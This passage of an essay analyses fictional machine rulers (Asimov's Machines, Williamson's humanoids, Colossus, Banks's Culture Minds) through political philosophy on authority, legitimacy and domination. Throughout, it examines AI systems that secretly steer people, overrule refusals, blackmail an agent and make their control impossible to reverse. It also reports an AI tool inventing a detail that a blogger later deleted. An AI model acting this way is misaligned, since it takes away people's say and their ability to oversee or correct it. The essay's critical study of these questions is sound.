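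In the epilogue, the mysterious object reports that it was a kind of envoy. It has judged from the reaction to its presence that the Culture shows "a fundamental unreadiness" for what it could have offered, and it leaves. The Minds have for once been treated as Contact treats a primitive planet. A stronger power has secretly observed them and made a decision about their future that they cannot appeal.

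### The war on Chel

The worst mistake in the series happens before *Look to Windward* begins. The Chelgrians, who evolved from predators, had a strict caste system. Contact's Minds decided that the castes were holding the Chelgrians back and secretly helped to create a movement for equality. This led to a civil war that killed billions of Chelgrians, and the Culture then admitted what it had done.

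This confession sets the Culture apart from Asimov's Machines, which, if Calvin is right, would have kept quiet. It hurt the Culture by giving a grieving species someone to blame, but it came after the deaths. The Chelgrians who supported the movement thought they were reforming their own society, and those who opposed it thought they were fighting fellow citizens. Some on each side might have acted differently if they had known about Contact.

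Jacobs says the novel never explains why the Minds failed to foresee the war. He suspects they are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. When Roberts asked Banks whether the disaster showed that the whole statistical approach was flawed, Banks said it proved only that "you'll never get it right every time". He added that the Culture includes the lesson in its statistics, which makes later interventions more cautious. He also said the Culture is horrified by the failure, which is almost unique, and ashamed of it.

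Banks's answer is reasonable if we count only total lives. Suppose the Culture intervened a hundred times, saving a hundred million lives in each of ninety-nine cases and causing five billion deaths in the other. It would still have saved 4.9 billion more people than it killed. But the people who gained and the people who died would live on different planets, and Contact would have asked none of them to accept the risk. The Minds themselves also keep the statistics and decide how much caution is enough. The Culture apologizes to the Chelgrians but gives them no say in what happens to the next species.

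Chel is also an exception to Banks's claim that the Culture didn't cause the troubles it tries to relieve, as Roberts pointed out to him.

In the novel, Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war, comes to Masaq' Orbital. Officially he is there to persuade the composer Ziller to go home, but his real task is to destroy the Hub and kill as many Culture citizens as the war killed Chelgrians, because the Chelgrian dead cannot enter their heaven until someone avenges them. His superiors have hidden his memory of the mission so that nobody can read it in his mind, and it comes back to him in stages. His position resembles Gurgeh's, except that Quilan's mission did not begin with deceiving him, since he knew the plan and agreed to it before he forgot it.

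The Hub discovers the plot and prevents the massacre. The people of the Orbital go to Ziller's concert without knowing how close they came to dying. They might have been able to do little with the news except panic, and a human police force might well have kept the plot secret too.

### Jacobs on hidden cruelty

At the end of *Look to Windward*, the Culture sends an assassin after one of the Chelgrians behind the plot. The assassin, a partly conscious "terror weapon" that takes the shape of a Chelgrian female, kills him with great cruelty and then stays for a while to look at the body. Jacobs asks what this was for. Nobody else is present, so the manner of the death can't frighten anyone. Learning that he was dead might make other plotters think again, but a painless death would have had the same effect.

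Jacobs sees this as the clearest sign that something has gone wrong beneath the Culture's stated niceness. He compares Special Circumstances to the locked closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also quotes a conversation in *Use of Weapons* between the agent Diziet Sma and Zakalwe, a soldier the Culture recruited from outside. Sma says that Special Circumstances works where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down, as physical laws do in a black hole. Zakalwe replies that to some people this might sound like "just a good excuse for bad behavior", and Sma admits that they may be right.

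The comparison with Omelas fits only loosely. Omelas would lose its happiness if anyone comforted the child, but the Culture would be just as rich if Contact had left Chel alone. The Culture's citizens would lose the feeling of being useful, which they value, but that feeling depends on Contact helping people, not hurting them. The torture is harder to excuse. It was either an unusual lapse or something that Special Circumstances permits, and nothing suggests that any Mind had to answer for it.

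Jacobs concludes that a society without internal struggles will always need external ones, so utopia requires enemies. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the Culture needs people it can help, and that some of them will have rulers who don't want the help.

### Heath on the urge to spread

Heath is more interested in why the Culture keeps growing than in cruelty. He argues that ways of life once lasted partly because they helped societies feed and defend themselves. Once technology has solved those problems, ways of life compete only on how well they spread, much as a chain letter can spread widely without benefiting its readers. The Culture attracts people with pleasure and freedom. Contact then makes other societies more like the Culture, and this work gives the Culture's citizens the purpose their easy lives lack. Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself.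 He likens it to *Star Trek*'s Borg, cyborgs who absorb every people they meet, and says Banks has tricked readers into sympathising with them.

Heath finds some support in *Use of Weapons*. The retired politician Beychae warns Zakalwe that the Culture may not be as disinterested as it claims. He thinks it believes that machines should run every civilisation, and adds, "Fewer people want that." The Minds do have an interest here, because when Contact opposes politicians who deny that machines can have experiences of any value, it is protecting beings like them. It may also be right.

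A commenter on the essay replied that the Borg comparison applies to any society, since all of them try to pass on their ways, and the Idirans certainly did. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't answer Heath's account of Contact. The stories contain better evidence against the claim that spreading is the Culture's only purpose. In *The State of the Art*, Contact leaves Earth alone as a control, to compare with planets where it has intervened. After the fall of Azad, it doesn't try to turn the empire into a copy of the Culture. The Culture has also put off Subliming (leaving the physical universe, as other advanced civilisations choose to do) because Banks thought it selfish to go while others needed help.

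Even if Heath is right about the motive, the interventions may still be good. A surgeon who operates because it gives her life meaning can still heal her patients. But that motive may make it hard for her to see when a patient would be better off without surgery.

### Is the Culture a dystopia?

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a blog essay from September 2025, goes further than Jacobs or Heath. It responds to people who recommend the novels as hopeful fiction about AI. It deliberately reads them against the grain, accepting the Culture's beliefs about itself only when events confirm them.

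The essay begins with the Culture's humans, who seem strangely alike. Even Gurgeh, supposedly an oddity, shares nearly all the Culture's values. A citizen could use the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones and teach them all the same creed, yet nobody has overrun the Culture this way. The author infers that the Minds must be preventing it, through very subtle propaganda or, more probably, genetic changes that keep people manageable.

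The author argues that intelligence alone can't be what makes a Mind kind, because some superintelligences outside the Culture don't share its ethics. A few of the Culture's own Minds go rogue, and other Minds destroy them. The author concludes that the Minds stay in line through force and by monitoring one another, and that the values of those present at the founding have been fixed ever since. On this view, the humans are well-fed pets, and Special Circumstances is a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents who would do the job better than any human.

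Readers raised several objections to the essay. One pointed to *Look to Windward*, where two groups argue for centuries over an immense cable-car system, and thought this showed real variety. The same reader doubted that Banks meant the Culture as a perfect utopia, since many of his agents lose heart and their missions have mixed results. Another said the essay was hardly contrarian, because *Consider Phlebas* already presents the Culture through the eyes of an enemy. A third could not find one of the ships the essay mentioned. The author replied that he had used an AI to remind himself of the plot of *Excession*, and that the AI had made up the ship. He deleted the line.

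The claim about genetic control is partly true but less sinister than it sounds. In a 1996 interview that Jacobs quotes, Banks said that the Culture's people had altered their own genetic inheritance to make themselves relatively sane and rational. If they did this to themselves, the first generation chose the change freely. Later generations inherited it without choosing it, as people inherit all their genes.

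The absence of clone armies from the novels is weak evidence of a secret policy, because Banks wrote ten books about an enormous society and must have left much of it out. An essay that treats everything the Culture says about itself as unreliable should be equally wary of inferring a secret policy from what the books don't mention.

The argument about surveillance is stronger. Jacobs notes that a Mind monitors everyone on its ship or Orbital. People can ask it to stop, and it seems to comply, but they cannot check. A machine was watching when Gurgeh cheated, and he tells a foreigner that it is hard to get away with a crime when everybody carries a terminal.

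Other readers replied that any lasting society needs some fixed values, since even "live and let live" is a value that many people reject. The Culture also changes its methods, as it did after Chel, and it tolerates groups that leave. But in these four novels, humans never persuade the Minds to change their basic aims. One reader defended this by saying that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let a computer choose the moves. That is sensible in chess, where everyone agrees that the point is to win. But Horza and Balveda disagree about what people should aim for, and a machine's skill at reaching a goal can't settle which goal is right.

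The essay's weakest point is its claim that human agents are useless. Gurgeh's victory damaged the empire because a living person beat the emperor at his own game, and Nicosar could have explained away defeat by a machine more easily. Gualeni adds that humans' unpredictability may be what makes the Culture interesting to the Minds. This would give humans a real role, though people also keep pets partly because they find them interesting.

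People can leave the Culture and hardly any want to, so "dystopia" seems too strong a word for it. The word "pets", which Banks himself came close to using, is harder to dismiss, and the treatment of Gurgeh is good evidence for it.

### Why the stories happen at the edges

Banks set his plots among spies, soldiers and foreign empires for practical reasons. As Jacobs says, Contact is where the conflict is, and it is hard to write a story about pleasant people who get everything they want. Banks told Roberts that he first invented the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, because he wanted a ferocious warrior to work for the good side. He also said he was drawn to people who choose violence, since they are the ones a society needs to understand.

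This choice of subject shows readers too much of some parts of the Culture and too little of others. Someone who knew a country only through novels about its secret service would think its government lied constantly, and might never learn that the buses ran on time. Novels also tend to be about plans that go wrong, so Chel gets a whole book while a successful reform on another planet gets a sentence. If such disasters are nearly unique, as Banks says, his readers encounter them far more often than his characters would.

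Most of the books follow the Culture's own people or those who work for it, and a manipulative drone narrates one of them. Distance from home can't fully explain the manipulation, because Gurgeh's trouble starts on his own Orbital. Special Circumstances used a peaceful citizen there much as it uses foreigners. Because it could hide this from him permanently, readers can't tell how often it happens.

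Readers also hear very little from the people whom Contact has helped. The Chelgrians speak at length because the Culture failed them, and the Azadians disappear from the story once their empire has gone. An exception is Holse in *Matter* (2008), a servant from a world of feuding warriors. He becomes a political leader there with the Culture's backing and looks forward to having streets named after him.

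## What people can still decide in each story

The rulers in these five works are all far more intelligent than the people under them, but they leave people very different powers.

| Work | Who sets the aims | Do people know they are ruled? | Is the reasoning beyond them or withheld? | What happens to those who refuse | Is there an exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Sledge, in a directive that nobody can change and the humanoids interpret | Yes | Mostly neither. The humanoids explain themselves, but hide what they know of Sledge's plot and lie about his operation | The humanoids overrule them and may operate on their brains | No |
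| "The Evitable Conflict" | The designers, through the First Law. If Calvin is right, the Machines have extended it to humanity | They know that the Machines plan the economy. If Calvin is right, they don't know that the Machines also steer people | Both. Nobody can check the calculations, and the Machines keep their policy to themselves | The Machines allow for it, and opponents lose their positions | None that anyone mentions |
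| *Colossus* | Two governments, whose orders to defend them the computers turn into a duty to prevent war | Yes, once Colossus has addressed the world | Partly both. People know its terms but can't read its language, and it conceals how much it knows | Colossus has them shot or fires missiles | No |
| "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" | Brautigan doesn't say | Probably, since the speaker looks forward to it | Brautigan doesn't say | Nobody refuses | No obvious one by the last stanza |
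| The Culture stories | Citizens and Minds together at home, mainly Minds in Contact's work abroad | Citizens know that Minds run their habitats. Gurgeh and many foreigners don't know when Contact is steering them | Both. No human can follow all of a Mind's thinking, and Special Circumstances keeps secrets | Citizens mostly face disapproval, though Gurgeh faces blackmail | Yes for citizens, on conditions. Foreign societies can't opt out of Contact's attention |

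### Understanding a ruler and being able to resist it

No human can check the calculations of Asimov's Machines or the Culture's Minds, but people in the Culture can do more about a decision they dislike. A pacifist there could vote against the Idiran war, lose the vote and move to a habitat that stayed neutral. If a steel director in Asimov's story ignores his instructions, the Machine allows for his habit in its next order, so his refusal changes little except his own career.

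People can also understand a ruler perfectly and be unable to decide anything. Aurora knows exactly why she can't have sweets but still can't have them. How much people can decide depends less on how much they understand than on whether refusing changes what happens and whether they can go somewhere the ruler's decisions don't apply.

Understanding is still useful to people who already have some power. Gurgeh and Vrasayana could at least have complained if they had known who was behind their troubles.

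A ruler may also treat different people very differently. The Culture lets its own citizens vote on a war, but Contact helped start one on Chel without asking any Chelgrian. The Chelgrians were not members of the Culture, so they did not have the option of leaving it.

### Raz on orders worth following

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains Raz's answer as two conditions. First, people must be more likely to do what they already have good reason to do by following the authority than by trying to work it out for themselves. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

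Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well but doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. If deciding for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over the matter. Where the board has authority, its rule replaces the reasons the board was supposed to weigh, and the member doesn't weigh them again. The rule doesn't replace reasons outside the board's remit, even trivial ones.

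The humanoids know more about diet than Aurora does, but her reasons for eating sweets include enjoying them, and the humanoids give that no weight. If they ignore what matters to her, following them won't reliably help her do what she has most reason to do. They might do better with traffic or poisons. But most people want to choose their own novels, even if the humanoids could choose better ones for them. Under Raz's test, the humanoids could therefore have authority over some subjects and none over others, but their directive doesn't let them accept such a limit.

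Colossus's ban on war may meet both conditions, although its birth quotas and experiments don't. Almost everyone has a strong reason not to die in a nuclear war, and no private citizen can prevent one by relying on their own judgment. Few people would insist that deciding for themselves whether to have such a war was more important than avoiding it. Placani notes that other moral considerations may matter even when an authority meets both conditions, and Colossus's killings are an obvious example.

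It is reasonable for Asimov's Machines to direct steel production, where a mill owner can do better by following their instructions. But Calvin suggests that they may also be leading people towards a farming society or a caste system. People have the most reason to decide for themselves on questions like whether to live in a caste system.

Placani objects that people may be unable to compare the benefit of better decisions with the value of making their own. Linter, for example, gives up some three centuries of life to live as people on Earth do, and it is hard to say how many years that would be worth to him. Sma thinks he has chosen badly, but she has no common scale to prove it. If nobody can make the comparison, Raz's test doesn't show whether the ship would have had the authority to take him home.

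### Steering that people don't know about

According to Raz, an authority creates duties simply by expressing an intention to impose them. Ching says the Machine gave Vrasayana no advice before his factory failed. Vrasayana therefore had no order to obey or refuse, so the question of whether obeying would have served him better than using his own judgment does not arise.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, as Placani quotes him, belief in the authority is "haphazard". People in Asimov's world can see that there are no shortages, and this is fairly good evidence that the Machines plan production well. They have no comparable evidence that they benefit when the Machines ruin their own opponents, and Calvin thinks people must not even learn about it. So Raz's account can support the Machines' open instructions but not their secret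 steering.

Gurgeh has the same problem. Even without the blackmail, he couldn't have judged whether the mission served his own aims, because nobody told him what it was for.

This doesn't prove that hidden steering is always wrong. Someone who hides a drunk friend's car keys gives no order and may be doing the right thing. But he needs a better defence than the fact that he gave no order, perhaps the accident he prevented or what the friend would say the next morning. Nobody plans to tell Vrasayana about the steering, so he won't have the friend's chance to judge it afterward.

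Calvin calls her explanation of what the Machines were doing a guess, so a defender of the Machines can't easily use it to show that people could know. Placani's main criticism of Raz is that his conditions give people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. She mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Byerley is being sensible in the same way when he hesitates to rely on Calvin's guess.

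### Estlund on knowing better

Raz starts from what an authority can do for the people who obey it. David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, instead distinguishes being right from being in charge. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but he denies that this gives those people any authority, asking, "what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

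*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out the argument that Estlund opposes: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Estlund denies that those who know should rule, whereas many democrats deny that there are true answers or that an elite knows them. His objection is especially useful for these stories because Asimov and Banks already grant that the machines know far more than people do.

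In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund considered giving economists or college graduates more political power. He argued that a reasonable citizen could doubt their judgment, given the history of such arrangements, so one can't expect every citizen to accept the experts' involvement as a justification for enforcing a decision. He didn't claim that their judgment was actually bad.

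By Estlund's standard, the Society for Humanity doesn't have to prove the Machines wrong. After about ten years without shortages, its members would find it hard to doubt the Machines' skill at managing steel production. But they could reasonably doubt that the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity, since nobody can check this and one Machine wouldn't explain a production error. The humanoids would reject this standard because they consider every doubt about the directive unreasonable.

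In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan quotes a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on someone, even if she knows it would do him good. This is very nearly Aurora's situation. But Brennan says his own case for rule by the knowledgeable depends on denying power over others to people who are too ignorant or incompetent to use it properly, not on rewarding experts with power.

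Colossus could use Brennan's argument to defend disarming the two governments. They might destroy the world by accident or in anger, so their claim to keep their missiles is weak, and it may be right for somebody to take the missiles away. But the argument doesn't give Colossus authority over how Forbin mixes a martini, which affects hardly anyone else. It also doesn't show that Colossus should have the missiles instead. If a ruler should be disarmed because it endangers millions of people who can't control it, that reason applies most strongly to Colossus.

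Estlund has to explain why a majority may give orders to people who disagree with it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he concedes that majorities boss people too, and says there is sometimes a good answer to why they may. The Minds have a fairly good answer when they carry out the result of a ballot, because the people affected had equal votes. When the *Arbitrary* decides whether Linter is sane, it can say only that it knows more than he does and wants to do right by him.

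### Pettit's kindly master

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave does what he wants only with the master's permission, and nothing forces the master to take the slave's interests into account. Pettit calls this domination, and defines freedom as its absence.

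This matters most when judging rulers who leave people alone, and little when judging the humanoids or Colossus, who interfere with people all the time. Brautigan's machines may never refuse anyone anything, but people who depend on their grace are still in the position of Pettit's slave.

The ship *Arbitrary* lets Linter stay on Earth. Raz would care largely about whether the ship judged well, while Pettit would object that Linter needed its permission. The Culture's ordinary citizens are less exposed to a single Mind's power, since they can vote, move to another habitat or appeal to other Minds. Pettit would give these checks some weight, but the strongest of them come from the Minds. Citizens are somewhat safer if the Minds watch one another, but they still need a Mind to take their side.

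One objection to Pettit's standard is that no Mind could meet it. A Mind can't make itself weak, and if it promised to obey human votes, only other Minds could hold it to the promise. By that standard, people could never be free while living near anything so powerful, however well it behaved. This may mean that the standard is too strict, or that people in the Culture are not free.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests a practical test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Underhill can't, because he could lose part of his brain if he doesn't tell his driver that he is perfectly happy. Ziller tells the Hub's avatar that he dislikes Minds making original art, and has nothing to fear from saying so. He is an honoured guest, so his case may not be typical. But even if the Minds are masters, their subjects don't behave much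 like slaves, since nobody in the four novels seems to flatter a Mind for safety.

### Did people ever have a say?

Byerley's horror and Pettit's complaint would both be misplaced if people had no freedom to begin with. Calvin tells Byerley that mankind never had a say in its own future, and Colossus tells the world that freedom is an illusion. Neither sets the argument out in full, but both need something like these steps:

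1. People have never controlled their own future. Calvin says that climate, war and economic forces controlled it, while Colossus points to domination by other people.
2. People can't lose control that they never had.
3. The machine only takes over from whatever was in control before.
4. So its rule costs people no self-direction, and hurts nothing except their pride.
5. The machine looks after them better than those forces or rulers did.
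6. So they have no good reason to object.

The claim that people never controlled their future is true if control means complete control, but people can direct their future without it. A farmer who can't stop a drought can still store grain, and voters who can't decide an election alone can change a law together. In Asimov's own story, people made a large decision about society's future themselves when an earlier movement kept robots from taking jobs on Earth.

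Even if people had never had any say, they could still lose the chance of getting one. Someone born into slavery has never been free, but he is worse off if a new master makes sure he can never escape, even if that master feeds him better. Calvin says that nobody can stop the Machines now, and Colossus has arranged that nobody can take back the missiles, so in both stories people lose the chance of having a say in the future.

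It also matters what was in control before. A drought and a Machine can both ruin a factory owner, but only the Machine can do it deliberately. People have gradually gained some control over impersonal forces, for example by digging wells, because those forces don't adapt to defeat them. Asimov's Machines do adapt, since they learn how an executive disobeys and correct for it. An impersonal force also gives no orders and needs no justification, whereas Raz is concerned with submission to another's will because it does need one. Pettit likewise treats a natural obstacle as a limit on what a person can do, but not as a master.

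The Machines threaten people's self-direction because they pursue an aim and adjust to resistance. They can do this without any personality, so the threat would remain even if Calvin replied that they have no personality and therefore no will to submit to.

Her best reply is that war and depression, unlike weather, result from human choices, and some people always had more influence over them than others. Once somebody can prevent a famine, leaving it to nature is also a decision about who will starve. People can't go back to being at the mercy of forces that nobody controls, because the Machines could now control them. Colossus can make the same reply more easily, since it mostly replaces generals and presidents, who certainly made their own choices.

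This is a strong reason for the Machines to prevent famines, but not for them to do so secretly or in a way that nobody can reverse. The Minds also prevent famines, yet they hold ballots and let people leave. Colossus is right that it took over from other rulers, but there were many of them, and people could sometimes play one off against another. Calvin's and Colossus's arguments show that people lost less than Byerley feared, but they don't show that people lost nothing.

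### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Raz and Estlund developed their accounts with human rulers in mind. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied arguments like Estlund's to government by computer. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, and so shape what people in the system can do. He sets aside computers that seize power and use it for their own ends, as Colossus arguably does. Asimov's Machines, whose advice executives follow because it works, fit his description well.

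He argues that a legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. This problem is separate from privacy and can arise even if nobody intends to hide anything.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated goods end up side by side. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the system plots a route for them. He thinks it would be wrong to govern citizens this way. They shouldn't have to follow every calculation, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, not just be assured that it gets good results.

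He thinks legitimacy also depends on results, and that algorithms may catch more tax evaders or treat minorities more fairly than officials do, so he doesn't conclude that governments should give up such systems. He considers having humans review the decisions, but says the reviewers would then become an elite whom everyone else had to trust. Byerley has this problem when he asks Susan Calvin about a Machine because he can't inspect it himself, and he can't check her either.

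*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of complicated ones. That may help people understand many real systems, but in Asimov's story no human can inspect the Machines at all.

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, weakens Danaher's requirement instead. He suggests that when people can't understand a decision, this counts against its legitimacy but doesn't settle the matter, and the government then has to justify itself. He also thinks it isn't enough that people could understand a system in principle. He imagines a town that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. A system that takes years of expensive study to understand is inaccessible in much the same way. Culture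 citizens have centuries of leisure to study, but this won't help with reasoning that no human could follow.

Human rulers aren't fully transparent either. Chomanski describes a queen who gives a prisoner clear and accurate reasons for her verdict, then a more realistic queen whose thinking also responds to things unrelated to the evidence. People who demand a complete explanation from a machine may be asking for more than any human judge has given.

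Volkov argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) that opacity does damage only when it leads to a further violation of people's rights or of what a ruler owes them. If Calvin is right, Villafranca's case supports this, because his main grievance is that he had no fair way to prove that the Machine had misled him. He would have had much less to complain about if someone independent of the Machine had given him a fair hearing, even if he had understood nothing about the Machine itself.

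Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have the obligations of human rulers, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them less strongly. This is plausible for Asimov's Machines, which Calvin says have no personality, but much less so for the Minds, who vote, keep promises and shun one another for bad behaviour.

Danaher holds that legitimacy requires participation as well as understanding, so his view is consistent with the humanoids being tyrants, since people understand them but have no part in their decisions. The Culture is a harder case for his view because its citizens take part in decisions that they can't fully understand. He would have to say that this makes the Culture less legitimate than it could be, even if it remains better than the alternatives.

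*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) agrees with Danaher that opacity damages legitimacy, and argues that the rules governing a system should be public, with reasons that ordinary people can understand. A superintelligent ruler could meet this requirement even if nobody could follow its calculations. For example, the Machines could announce that they may ruin a few factory owners to protect themselves, and explain why they think this is best for humanity. People could then form an opinion about that policy without understanding the steel figures.

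## What the stories count as loss and as gain

A ruler with no right to rule may still make people's lives better, so what people gain and lose is a separate question from what they can decide. What counts as a gain or a loss depends partly on who is speaking. Madame Szegeczowska, the tired official who runs Europe in "The Evitable Conflict", compares its peace to that of Greece under Rome and calls it "a sort of death, but it was restful". The claim that wars have stopped is better supported than her opinion, because nobody in the story is fighting one. In Brautigan's poem we hear only the speaker, and all the gains he describes are things he hopes for.

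| | What characters say | What the plot shows | What the author said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain: no war or want | Byerley reports it, and Colossus promises it | The Machines deliver both. The Culture ends want but still fights | Banks describes people free from hunger and want |
| Gain: health | Colossus promises to end disease | The humanoids restore the dying Sledge's body | Banks gives people three and a half to four centuries of life |
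| Gain: leisure and play | Brautigan's speaker longs to be free of labour | Gurgeh spends his life on games | Banks makes human work "indistinguishable from play" |
| Gain: closeness to nature | Brautigan's speaker wants to return to it | The humanoids turn building lots into parks | Banks would leave the wilderness alone |
| Loss: useful work and skill | Sledge finds "utter futility" | Gay gives up the violin | Banks thinks people hate to feel useless |
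| Loss: risk | Sledge wants people free to risk their lives | Frank loses his football | Williamson remembers his crib as a prison |
| Loss: privacy | Forbin bargains for an unwatched bedroom | Colossus watches him day and night | Williamson agrees that a urine test resembles a humanoid |
| Loss: knowing that one is being steered | Calvin thinks people are happier not knowing | Gurgeh never learns who blackmailed him | Banks concedes that the Culture's language isn't neutral |
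| Loss: a say in the common future | Byerley is horrified to lose it | Colossus keeps the missiles | Banks thinks good planning needs people's participation |
| Loss: understanding | Calvin remarks on it drily | Scientists can't read the computers' language | Banks describes the delight of it, mainly for AIs |

### Which gains arrive

In the story, the Machines bring peace and plenty, and Asimov shows the change through the family of Ching, who runs the Eastern Region. Ching's great-grandfather died in the Japanese invasion of China and his grandfather lived through a civil war, and nobody but their children knew or cared. Ching now looks after the economic welfare of half the people on Earth. On his office wall he keeps a hand-drawn map of an acre or two of old China, with the hut where his grandfather was born. The narrator reports this without irony, so it is better evidence of what the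 story counts as gain than Ching's own satisfaction with the Machine.

In the film of *Colossus*, the computer brings peace but only promises other benefits, and famine doesn't end until the 1974 sequel. The Culture has ended material want but still fights wars, including one with the Idirans.

The humanoids bring more benefits than their reputation suggests. In the text that Moskowitz reprints, Sledge says he once thought he had found the end of war, crime, poverty and inequality. He adds that he was wrong, but he goes on to describe people who are idle, and doesn't say that any are poor or at war. The humanoids also have no interest in punishment. When Underhill, angry about his ruined business, drives through a stop light, a humanoid overtakes him and merely asks him to drive safely. It explains that nobody will need police once every human being is "completely supervised". Many drivers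 would prefer such a request to a fine, though they might change their minds once the humanoids took their cars.

Brautigan's speaker most wants to be close to nature, and even the humanoids provide some of that. As businesses in Two Rivers close, the humanoids pull down the buildings and turn the lots into parks, and they put most of their own industrial plants underground to spare the landscape. Banks's Orbitals also hide their industry, on a larger scale. Their factories lie in hollows under mountains that somebody designed, so that the land above can look rural. In Brautigan's forest, by contrast, the computers stand in plain view among the pines.

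Williamson and Banks both give people leisure, but Williamson's humanoids have a narrow idea of it. Underhill wants his tools, but the basement door marked WORKSHOP is locked and has no keyhole. When he asks a humanoid what is behind another door, marked GAME ROOM, it opens at once. The room is bare because the humanoids are still making the equipment. They want people to play, but only with things the humanoids choose. People in the Culture choose their own games, including some so absorbing that a player can forget the real world exists.

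At the start of *I, Robot*, Calvin mentions another gain, companionship. She tells the reporter that before robots, humanity faced the universe alone and without a friend. Her view is unusual because she prefers robots to people, but Gloria in "Robbie", the book's first story, also loves her robot nursemaid and doesn't want to play with anyone else, which her mother counts as a loss.

### Useful work, risk and privacy

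Williamson puts the most emphasis on the loss of useful work. Sledge says the humanoids brought "something worse than war and crime and want and death", which was futility. They were better than people at everything, "swimming or chess, singing or archeology", and art could only reflect how pointless life had become. Sledge has seen a war kill most of a planet's people, so he doesn't make the comparison lightly. But he feels guiltier about the humanoids than anyone else does, which may affect his judgment, and he doesn't mention asking other people whether they would prefer the war.

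Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, denies that the Machines have cost people any worthwhile work. He says the human brain must still discover new data and devise new concepts, as it always has, and that capable people are still in high demand. Ngoma asks whether his Capital City looks as if the human race were running out of initiative, and the narrator, who describes the city "in golden glory under a golden sun", seems to agree that it doesn't. The narrator says that Europe alone has offered nothing radically new to human culture, but the Machines can't have started its decline, because its population has been falling for half a century and they have directed the economy for only about ten years.

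Mackenzie's reassurance holds only while people are better than the Machines at thinking of questions. Calvin thinks the Machines respond to the whole state of the world as well as to what people ask them. If she is right, people may already have lost that advantage.

Williamson also emphasized the loss of risk most, and he had a personal reason. He told McCaffery that he spent his first three years on a ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers, bears and mountain lions. His father built a crib, which became "a psychological prison" because his mother kept him in it when he needed to get out and crawl. He remembered feeling trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. So the over-protection he blamed for the mood of "With Folded Hands" was physical confinement, and had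 little to do with his later, lonely boyhood on a farm.

Williamson's mother may well have been right to keep him off the floor, since the scorpions were real, but he still lost something by it. His experience suggests that protection can do harm even when the danger is serious, though it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Most complaints about over-protection, by contrast, assume that the danger is small. But Williamson also told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that Western society had exaggerated the freedom of the individual.

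Nothing threatens the deer in Brautigan's forest, and the speaker doesn't miss the danger. Banks's characters keep more risk in their lives than they have to. They could make themselves biologically immortal, and some do, but most die after three or four centuries and think that death gives shape to life.

Jones emphasizes the loss of privacy most, through the cameras that follow Forbin. Forbin wants an unwatched bedroom mainly so he can plot against Colossus. Underhill also needs to act unseen. Before he steals his tools, he makes sure a humanoid will be busy washing Aurora's hair for half an hour. A second humanoid, which he didn't know was in the house, then appears beside him and asks what he wishes. All the humanoids share one brain, so each knows what the others see.

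Privacy matters in both stories because people can't organise resistance without it. Its value to someone who isn't planning to resist is harder to say. Brautigan's speaker treats being watched over as a form of love. An adult might reasonably object to a parent who looked in on them every night, though a sleeping child loses nothing when a parent does so.

### Being steered, and having a say

Banks puts the most emphasis on the loss of knowing that one is being steered. Gurgeh spends the rest of his life mistaken about who blackmailed him. Calvin considers this loss minor because she thinks the truth would only upset people. Asimov had shown the appeal of her view earlier in "Robbie", where the robot races eight-year-old Gloria to a tree. He could easily win, but he slows to a crawl ten feet from the tree. Gloria touches it first and boasts that she can beat him any day.

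It is hard to object to this, since the race is only a game and Gloria will eventually work out what happened. It would matter more if those victories led her to bet her savings on a race as an adult. Byerley is closer to that position, because he is about to act on his belief that people still run the world with the Machines' help. He plans to outlaw a society and dismiss its members, although the Machines have already dealt with them if Calvin is right.

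Byerley's horror is the strongest protest in these works against people losing their say in the common future. Szegeczowska thinks the loss matters little. After seven thousand years of war, she says, Europe finds peace pleasant, and the rest of the Earth is welcome to go on struggling. Byerley answers that Rome fell in the end and "the opium dream was over". She says there are no barbarians left, and he replies that people can be their own barbarians.

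Byerley's reply shows only that the peace might end, which is no reason to dislike it while it lasts. A better objection is that Szegeczowska says "we" on behalf of three hundred million people, some of whom disagree with her. The small economic troubles of the past few months have caused considerable unrest in Spain, so at least one province isn't as content as she is.

### Is it only pride that suffers?

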